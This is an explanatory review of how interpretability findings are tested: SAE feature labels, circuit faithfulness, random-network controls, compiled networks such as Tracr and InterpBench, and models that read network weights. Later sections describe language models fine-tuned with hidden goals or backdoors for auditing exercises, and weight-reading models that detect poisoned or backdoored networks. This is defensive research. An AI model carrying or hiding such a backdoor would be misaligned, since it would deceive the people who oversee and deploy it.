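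A failed edit suggests that a label is wrong but doesn't prove it. Later layers sometimes compensate for a change (the hydra effect), so disabling a feature can have little effect even when the feature matters. A successful edit isn't conclusive either. RAVEL trains a filter to choose which feature values to transfer, so a high score shows that some combination of features controls which country the model names, but not that each feature has the right label.

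### Replacing everything outside a circuit

Most tests of circuits rely on activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains as three runs of the network. The first run uses a normal sentence, such as one from the "Mary and John" task. The second uses a corrupted version without the information that matters, for instance with "Sam" as the giver, so that no name repeats. The third uses one of these sentences but replaces a single component's activation with the one from the other sentence. The component is necessary if its corrupted activation spoils the normal run, and sufficient if its normal activation repairs the corrupted run.

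Researchers test a whole circuit for faithfulness by replacing the activations of everything outside it. If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points higher than "John", and the gap is 3.6 points after the replacement, the circuit preserves 90% of the behaviour.

The result depends on whether researchers replace the original activations with zeros, an average, or activations from another sentence. An average over many "Mary and John" sentences still contains what those sentences have in common, so the parts of the network outside the circuit keep supplying some relevant information. Leo Gao's team made its test of sparse circuits harder by averaging over the model's general training text instead, as Gao explains in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

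The result of testing a circuit also depends on which connections researchers keep. A circuit usually includes only some of the connections between its components, but in many studies researchers leave all of a component's outgoing connections intact during the test. In experiments by Makou and colleagues, this looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Which checks are independent?

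The free R-value is a good check on a protein structure because it measures how well the model predicts diffraction spots that crystallographers never used to build it. Few checks on a feature label or a circuit are as independent of the method that produced it.

Detection scoring has the safeguard of testing labels on new passages, but the same language model often writes and judges the labels, and the test doesn't check the feature itself. Faithfulness scores are often even less independent, because many automated methods choose a circuit's components by their effect under patching. A test that patches the same kind of sentence will therefore favour those components.

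Changing an SAE feature and observing the network's output is the most independent of the common checks on the feature's label. The SAE was trained only to reconstruct activations, and the labelling model was given only passages, so neither was fitted to the output. The closest equivalent for a circuit is to test it on inputs or tasks that weren't used to find it.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a test of this kind on six tasks and five language models. They first built circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks, the transformer components that process each token separately. For most tasks, disabling the task's circuit did more damage than disabling an equally large random set of components, which is the usual control. But disabling a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage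 points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for almost everything.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Typically, about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit belonged to the task's common circuit, compared with 78% to 89% of the larger components.

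Li and Subramani also found that the two discovery methods produced very different circuits for the same task. On average, the two circuits shared 23% of their combined components. One of the methods found circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 56%, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task.

### Good scores for random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a sound test of learned features should score it much lower than a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies with random weights, then had a language model label and score 100 features from each SAE.

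The fuzzing scores were often similar for trained and untrained networks, especially for the largest model, though the gap was wider for the smallest. A further control gave each occurrence of a word a new random code, so that the network could not recognise the same word twice. Scores then fell nearly to chance, so the test does detect something, but a network can have it without training.

The labels for random networks may have been accurate. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to one word, and a label that names that word is accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract features.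 The label scores did not reflect this difference. The team concludes that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They used normal activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B but prevented parts of the SAE from learning freely. In one version, each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones, with label scores of 0.87 against 0.90 and RAVEL scores of 0.73 against 0.72.

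This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a direction can change a lot in training while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. It can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a quite different direction that the network uses. The stricter versions are more informative. With fixed random directions, the RAVEL score fell to about 0.6. With fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7. These tests can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, though by a smaller margin than their users might assume.

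In sparse probing, a common test, researchers look for the single feature that best identifies a known property of a text, such as its language or sentiment. In one comparison, SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as normal SAEs, so the test did not distinguish the two. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one is likely to match the property by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper proposes that researchers routinely repeat each analysis on randomised networks and report only findings that exceed the results from those networks.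 It calls this a low bar and suggests further comparisons, such as randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained copy.

Retraining the SAE with a new seed is another useful control, since it reveals a difference that label scores alone can miss. Few features from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights came back after retraining. In the trained GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores among stable features as among unstable ones.

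### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two incompatible explanations can also both pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to examine every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

A network could compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and combine the answers. Both methods always give the same output, but they use different intermediate steps, so at most one should be the right account of a given set of neurons.

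The team found 85 circuits within this tiny network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways, all consistent with the activations. The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

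Large language models might have fewer alternative explanations, because they fit many skills into the same weights. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this: networks that learned up to four functions at once had fewer valid explanations per function. But other researchers have since found multiple circuits in language models.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the "Mary and John" task, penalizing the reuse of connections from circuits they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. They also found a circuit with just three connections, and whichever one of the three they excluded, they could still find a good alternative.

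It is less clear whether GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only once the search has cut away most of the network around it. A powerful search might assemble a circuit that can do the task but doesn't show how the intact model does it.

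Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested small groups of neurons exhaustively. One experiment shows how a standard control, comparison with random neurons, can wrongly suggest that a group of neurons holds particular information. Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The model depended on the 12 neurons, but they carried no detectable information about any particular city. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so giving them their values from a different capital question had almost no effect.

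In a second experiment, three small models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was the intermediate step, and the model often gave that step as its answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. The study is small, but it shows that a group of neurons can cause an answer without being the only group that can.

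Circuits that look different may also be versions of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but each worked about equally well at the other token frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits retained at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests separated the two mechanisms.

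*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a contrasting result, that circuits for variants of one task often worked poorly on each other's inputs. Both results can be right for their own tasks. To find out which applies, researchers can run each circuit on the other's inputs, which is more informative than counting shared connections.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having multiple explanations may not matter if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists use more than one formulation of classical mechanics. Multiple explanations matter more for a training catalogue, because researchers who score an interpreter by how closely it reproduces one published circuit may penalise it for finding another that is equally good.

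### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Some researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. A simple algorithm for the "Mary and John" task has one intermediate step, which determines whether the names come in the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary) or ABAB (Mary, John, Mary, John). To test whether a network contains this step, researchers take the part of an activation that supposedly represents the order and replace it with the same part from a sentence with the other order. If the network uses this algorithm, it should switch to the other name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that have the predicted effect.

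The researchers first train a mapping that separates the relevant part of the activation from the rest. Most studies allow only linear mappings, which can do little more than rotate the activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what follows if nonlinear mappings are also allowed. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it, there is a mapping that matches the two.

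A network's activations usually preserve all the information in its input, so a flexible mapping can compute the order of the names and then produce whatever activation leads to the desired answer. The researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the mapping performed.

The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, not that anyone could find it with limited data. But Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings and tested them on new sentences. Flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear mappings approached 100% only in a fully trained model that had learned the task. Linear mappings are therefore more informative, but they may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way. The researchers know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

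The same problem affects explainer models trained to turn activations into text, because they are also very flexible mappings. If an explainer outputs the correct order of the names, it may have computed that order from traces of the input in the activations, without the target model ever having computed it.

### Checking features against known biology

For protein language models, unlike most language models, researchers can check features against a large set of expert annotations made for other purposes. In the Swiss-Prot database, biologists record what is known about individual proteins, such as where they bind other molecules. *InterPLM* used it to check SAE features from ESM-2, a small protein language model. The biologists had never seen the features, so their annotations are independent of both the SAE and any model that labels its features.

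The researchers compared each feature with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the feature's activity that falls within the concept, and recall, $R$, is the share of the concept that the feature covers.

Even here, the researchers had to decide what counts as a match. In the test data, one feature was active only on two particular amino acids in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA, so its precision was 1. But the annotation covers a region hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall was only 0.011 and its F1 score would have been about 0.02. The researchers counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and the F1 score to 1. This is sensible for a feature that detects the region from a small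 part of it, but it makes the test easier to pass.

By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with at most 46 individual neurons. The researchers chose the matches on one set of proteins and confirmed them on another, which guards against the chance matches that inflate sparse probing. They also repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. No features from this copy matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each responded to a particular type of amino acid, much like the single-word features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks. The outside annotations therefore separated the trained network from the random one, whereas label scores often did not.

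A match with Swiss-Prot shows that a feature is active where biologists have recorded an annotation, but not that ESM-2 uses the feature when it predicts an amino acid. A feature could follow binding sites closely because they tend to contain certain sequences, while the network's prediction depends on something else. The researchers got better evidence of a role in the computation by changing some features and observing matching changes in the network's predictions.

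Missing annotations also can't prove a label wrong. Fewer than 20% of the features matched a concept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions for others, and the researchers tested 1,200 features by using the descriptions to predict activity in new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. This result is useful, but people use the same kind of check for ordinary language models. Sometimes the database is at fault. The researchers used features to suggest annotations it lacked, much as predictions in CASP exposed mistakes in laboratory structures.

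### Making the tests stricter

Gao argues that researchers can address such problems by tightening their measures step by step. All current measures have flaws, but Gao does not think these flaws are holding the field back, since existing techniques still score zero on the strictest measures. Researchers therefore have to use weaker measures for now and move to stricter ones as their techniques improve.

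One strict test of feature labels is to replace a layer's real activations with activations that a language model has estimated from the labels. If the labels contain everything that matters, the network should work as well as before. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of a language model. The network's predictions became about as bad as when they replaced the layer's output with zeros, so the labels had preserved almost nothing the network could use. The result was similar when they repeated the test with an SAE.

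Labels can do well in detection and still fail this test, because even a low error rate produces many false features when most features are inactive. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active on a typical token. If a language model using the labels marks 1% of the inactive features as active, it will add about 163 false features, more than twice the number of real ones. The same error rate would barely lower the score on a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

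The other strict test, causal scrubbing, applies to circuits. An explanation of a circuit implies that certain inputs are interchangeable at each step. For example, if a component only detects whether a name repeats, swapping its activation on one sentence with a repeated name for its activation on another should not change the model's behaviour. Researchers make all such swaps at once and measure how much the behaviour changes. This tests the described role of each component, whereas an ordinary faithfulness test checks only that the right components are in the circuit. Gao acknowledges that even the team's own sparse circuits have passed only a weaker test.

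*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a newer way to score an explanation, in which a second model rebuilds the activation from the text alone. This gives an exact numerical error, but a false statement in the text could still help the second model rebuild the activation, so *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores made-up content separately.

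The history of the PDB supports Gao's argument for gradual improvement. Biologists had learned a great deal from the archive in the 21 years before Axel Brünger proposed the free R-value. But crystallographers already had measurements that could contradict a model, and the free R-value made better use of them. Interpretability researchers still have to decide which observations a wrong explanation should fail to predict.

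Gao also argues that researchers have little incentive to run harder tests unless their colleagues learn to value the extra work, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test. One commenter on the essay doubted that stricter tests would be enough. Networks can compensate for an intervention, and some attention heads counteract the behaviour under study, so it is hard to rule out that an unexamined part of the network would show an explanation to be wrong.

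## Can networks be built whose mechanism is known beforehand?

Researchers can avoid the lack of an agreed answer by building networks that carry out a chosen algorithm, so the mechanism is known beforehand. A computer can do most of this work, so it could produce very many training examples for an automated interpreter.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. Users write the program in RASP, a small language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP block, and an operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

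One of their programs works out, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It first marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it is not. It then averages the marks up to the current position:

$$f_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the mark for token $j$ and $f_i$ is the answer at position $i$. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

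Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values each operation can produce.
3. It translates each operation into an attention or MLP block, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the activations.
6. It writes out the weights.

The network for this program has 14-dimensional activations. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. An MLP block writes the marks. An attention head then averages them by giving equal weight to every token up to the current one. At the fourth token of "xacx", it writes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The network also has two layers that do nothing, because Tracr's transformers always alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

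Anyone can look up what each dimension of a compiled network stands for. But most of the network's weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension, so it lacks superposition, which is a large part of why trained networks are hard to interpret.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make Tracr's networks more natural by adding superposition. They trained a compression step that squeezed the activations into fewer dimensions and kept the other weights fixed. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compression dropped the letters that didn't matter and made some of the remaining variables share dimensions. A sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer closely matched the original's. It seemed to have switched to a different way of encoding each number's target position, so Tracr's description was no longer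 an exact ground truth for it.

### Retraining with a fixed circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to use the circuits of compiled ones. They decided in advance which attention heads and MLP blocks would carry out each step of the program, then trained the network towards three goals:

- It gives the right output.
- If the researchers replace the activation of a component in the circuit with its activation from another input, the output changes exactly as the program's would.
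- If they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the output stays the same.

In the letter-counting program, the main input might be "xacx" and the other input "aaxa". The marks for "aaxa" are 0, 0, 1 and 0. If the researchers run the network on "xacx" but swap in the "aaxa" activation of the block that writes the marks, the network should output 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4. If they instead swap in the "aaxa" activation of an unused attention head, the output should still be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

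Gupta and colleagues found that an earlier training method, which lacked the third goal, produced networks in which components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. They added the third goal and trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap had the required effect every time on held-out inputs.

The full collection has 86 networks, 85 from RASP programs and one from a simplified version of the "Mary and John" circuit. In an example the team examined, the weights were distributed very similarly to those of an ordinarily trained network. The team also ran an automated circuit-finding method on 11 tasks. Its results on ordinary networks were closer to its results on the retrained networks than to those on the compiled ones.

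InterpBench can separate methods that had performed about equally well on circuits people had worked out by hand. ACDC, which finds circuits by intervening on connections, was clearly better on InterpBench than subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. This may be partly because subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, and the way InterpBench's networks were trained left their gradients very small.

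The ground truth is also slightly less certain than in Tracr. Setting components outside the circuit to zero can change the output, even though swapping their activations does not. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers distrust the zeroing test. Each network performs only one small task, so it has too few features for a useful test of SAEs. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, have since added role labels to 84 of the circuits.

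### Functions, features and hidden behaviours

FIND is a set of functions, each fully known beforehand, that imitate components of a network. An interpreter chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the function in words. MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* reports that interpretability agents could infer a function's structure but needed to get better at capturing local details. There is no network to look inside, so FIND tests only descriptions of behaviour.

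Researchers can test SAEs on artificial activations, which they make by choosing some feature directions and adding them together in random combinations. They then check whether an SAE recovers the directions, as Gerasimov and colleagues did in their experiment on crowded features. In such tests, the researchers know every feature and when it is active. But they have assumed that features are directions that add up, which is in doubt for real networks. There is also no network that uses these features to compute anything.

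Researchers can also fine-tune a full language model to have a hidden goal or a backdoor (a trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour) and ask others to find it. These models are as complex as ordinary ones. But because training determines how the model produces the behaviour, the researchers know which goal or backdoor an auditor should find but not the mechanism behind it.

Auditors can succeed at part of such a task. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small language models as plain text, with no way to run code. In 10 of 10 runs, Astra picked out a model poisoned during its original training, and in 7 of 10 it picked out one poisoned by later training. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

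| Source of known answers | What the researchers know | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | The algorithm and where each variable is stored | Natural weights and superposition |
| InterpBench | The algorithm and which components carry out each step | How each component encodes its result |
| FIND | The whole function | A network that computes it |
| Artificial activations | Every feature and when it is active | Any computation that uses the features |
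| Implanted behaviours | The behaviour | The mechanism behind it |

### Training a model to read weights

With compiled networks, a model can be trained to predict a program from weights, much as AlphaFold predicts a structure from a sequence. A model that takes another network's weights as input is called a meta-model. According to Atkinson's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024), Langosco and colleagues trained meta-models in 2023 to write RASP programs from the weights of Tracr-compiled networks and to detect backdoors in image networks.

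In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a similar system on about 533,000 pairs of programs and networks, more than twice the number of entries in the PDB. They generated random programs of 5 to 12 lines, discarded faulty ones and compiled the rest into networks. The system takes each table of weights as one token and generates the program piece by piece. It has much the same design as OpenAI's speech-to-text model, Whisper.

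On 1,000 new programs, the meta-model reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its answers behaved the same as the original program. The 73% may overstate its ability to handle new programs. In a sample of the data, about 60% of programs behaved the same as at least one other program, so many of the test programs probably had an equivalent in the training set. The 26% probably understates its ability, because two different programs can compile to the same weights and only one of them counts as an exact match.

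Thurnherr and Riesen did not test the meta-model on trained networks, whose weights are dense and much less orderly. The meta-model also has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it reads. At that ratio, reading the largest Gemma 3 model would require a meta-model with 27 trillion weights.

Atkinson's own experiment used networks that had learned from data. To make each of 60,000 networks, Atkinson copied an image classifier with 1.2 million weights, reset about 400,000 of the weights, and retrained the copy to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object. A meta-model given only the retrained weights identified the right kind 71.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

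Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, so each network has an enormous number of equivalent sets of weights. Atkinson therefore trained the meta-model on up to 400 reordered copies of each network. With these copies, the right kind was among the meta-model's top ten predictions for 86% of networks, up from 47%.

The meta-model did much worse on networks trained to recognise two kinds of object, where its top two predictions were both right only 1.4% of the time. In another test, Atkinson moved neurons without moving all their connections, which should destroy what the network had learned. The meta-model's accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, so its predictions depended partly on general statistics of the weights and not only on what the network computed.

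Atkinson also trained networks of 5,000 weights to follow one of two rules about strings of letters. A small meta-model needed more than 100,000 example networks to learn even this simple distinction well. OpenFold could learn from far fewer proteins, but it also had evidence from related sequences, and Atkinson's meta-model had nothing comparable.

### Reading weights to find backdoors

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read transformers with about 2,000 parameters. They first taught it to predict a small transformer's output from its weights and an input. When the model had to calculate a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. A predictor that ignored the block's weights could do just as well, so the model had apparently learned to ignore them. Accuracy rose to 99% on new transformers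 when the model did one multiplication at a time and ordinary code handled the steps in between.

In the second part of the study, the researchers trained a model to answer questions about defects in networks, such as whether a network had neurons that never became active. The training set contained about 4,400 networks with ten kinds of deliberate but harmless defect, and none with a backdoor. The researchers then used the model's answers to give new networks a suspicion score.

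They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model reached 0.93 on a standard type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture that included types designed to be hard to detect. A simple statistical detector did slightly better than the model on the standard type within the mixture (0.93 against 0.89). On a fainter type, the detector was no better than guessing, while the model reached 0.77.

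This is encouraging evidence that a reader can learn from one kind of example and apply it to another. The errors would still be a problem in practice, because at the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the model also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 networks had backdoors, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones. Kabra and colleagues add that the model detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not the mechanism itself, and that feeding all of a network's weights to a language model becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

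### General-purpose models as readers

A general-purpose model can do some of this without special training. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was shown the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. Astra could also write the weights of working networks from scratch. Maier cautions in *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that some of the experiments rest on only three or four correct answers to toy problems.

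The basic result has held up in further tests. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game for all 12 networks, and fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets ten reading tasks, such as finding induction heads in a transformer without running it. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, averaged 0.93 out of 1 on these tasks, and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. Both did much worse at repairing networks.

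Models that write weights are also a new source of networks whose mechanism is known beforehand. Astra wrote the weights for a network that plays Breakout and described its design. Some units track which way the ball is moving, others predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to turn the network back into ordinary code. The models could analyse the weights with Python but could not run the network. Both produced programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

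Such networks could be more varied than Tracr's. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) similarly starts from explanations and writes weights to implement them. But the approach works best when a task has a clear program. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network and 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit.

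Reading trained networks proved harder than reading written ones. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games of their own. Astra identified where things were on the board, which a person can also see from a simple heatmap of the first layer's weights. It mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar weakness in Opus 5.5, using image networks with about 125,000 weights. The model correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of animals and vehicles, and found that their outputs fell into two groups, which were the animals and the vehicles. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, the model still found the two groups but named the classes in the standard order, so every pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook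 a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on CIFAR-10's animals. Most of these results come from single runs, but they suggest that the model filled gaps in its reading of the weights with memorised facts about famous datasets.

Fazl Barez of Oxford University told the Hindustan Times, for its article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had learned from earlier human-led experiments. Goworek and colleagues also suspect that interpretability papers and code in the training data helped, as did training on programming tasks. If so, published research has already served as a kind of training catalogue, though it contains more methods and worked analyses than labelled features.

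### Do simple networks prepare an interpreter for real ones?

The main objection to manufactured examples is that they lack the overlapping features of large trained models. Astra's written network for Breakout uses only 4% of its weights, which are typically about 10 in size, while a network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights, which are typically 0.08 in size. An interpreter that learned only from networks like Astra's would never have had to separate two features stored in the same neurons.

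The evidence on transfer mostly supports the objection. The same model that turned a written network into exact code missed most of the mechanics in trained ones. This comparison is loose because reproducing a network's behaviour in code is a different task from working out an unfamiliar game. Atkinson's meta-model struggled with a much smaller change, from one kind of object to two. Kabra and colleagues' results are more favourable, but their reader transferred between kinds of defect in tiny networks, not to large networks.

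AlphaFold's self-generated training examples used real protein sequences, so the inputs resembled those the network would later receive, and only the structures were uncertain. With compiled networks, the answers are certain but the inputs are unrealistic. Unrealistic inputs are a more serious problem for training, because a system can learn from answers with occasional mistakes but has little chance of learning about patterns that never appear in its input.

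Manufactured networks are safer to use for testing. Lindner and colleagues call success on them a minimum bar, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in a small network won't find the right one in a leading language model. Testing still needs some care, because InterpBench's tiny gradients could make a method fail for reasons that don't apply to ordinary networks.

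Some networks fall between manufactured and ordinary ones because they learn their own mechanism but are designed to make it easier to read. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained a modified transformer on data and then automatically converted it into a Python program that does exactly the same thing. This gives a set of weights and a matching program, although nobody chose the algorithm. But the conversion works only because the design restricts what the network can learn.

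OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have fewer restrictions, but researchers have to work out their circuits after training. According to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, Leo Gao estimates that the model is at most as capable as GPT-1, from 2018. AlgZoo, from the Alignment Research Center, is a collection of very small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Researchers know each network's task but not the method it learned, so someone still has to establish the right explanation before it can serve as a training example.

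## What happens when feature labels are used as training data?

The features in published dictionaries come from real language models, but their labels are another model's guesses, which is the opposite of the problem with compiled networks. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should use these catalogues as training data instead of treating them as the end of an analysis. This is the central step in the argument from the PDB, and several teams have now tried it.

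In an early example, the research lab Transluce released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, along with the 8-billion-parameter explainer model it had fine-tuned to write them (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). By automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. More recent explainers are trained on the labels of SAE features.

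### From a direction to a label

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained explainers to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries with about 131,000 features for each layer, and their labels came from Neuronpedia. The team held out 50 features per layer for testing, or 1,550 in total.

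Li and colleagues gave the explainer questions such as "What does X mean at layer 12?" At the explainer's input, they replaced the list of numbers for X with the feature's direction. The explainer saw no text on which the feature was active, so it had to produce the label from the direction alone. Training made this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\big[\log p(y \mid \Pi_\ell v, \ell)\big]$$

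Here $v$ is the feature's direction, $\ell$ is its layer, $y$ is its label, and $p$ is the probability the explainer gives the label. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training features. $\Pi_\ell$ is a matrix of learned weights that translates the direction into the explainer's coordinates. The team used this matrix only for explainers that were not closely related to the target.

Suppose the label is "city names". If the explainer gives a probability of 0.5 to "city" and then 0.8 to "names", the whole label has a probability of 0.4 and the loss is about 0.92. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.21.

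Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label, from 0 to 1. They also used simulation scoring to measure how well the description predicted the feature's real activations. They tested the explainers on two kinds of direction that were not in their training data: the raw activation for a piece of text, and the difference between the activations for two similar sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome.

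| Source of the description | Match with label | Prediction: features | Prediction: raw activations | Prediction: differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.762 | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 0.770 | 0.446 | 0.493 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 0.703 | 0.406 | 0.211 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 0.639 | 0.395 | 0.126 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned and then trained | 0.741 | 0.452 | 0.338 | 0.206 |
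| Nearest neighbour | 0.585 | 0.337 | 0.389 | 0.185 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained (best of five) | 0.401 | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.210 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 1 | 0.433 | – | – |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the training feature with the most similar direction and copies its label. It shows how well an explainer could do just by memorising the catalogue. Copying worked fairly well, but the trained Llama 3.1 8B explainer beat it on every measure, so the explainer had learned something more general than a list of labels.

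Training on labels helped less with raw activations. A copy of Llama without this training scored 0.433 when the team tried five strengths for the inserted direction and kept the best description, while the trained explainer scored 0.497. Training on single features still improved the descriptions of whole activations, even though these usually combine many features.

### How many labels it takes

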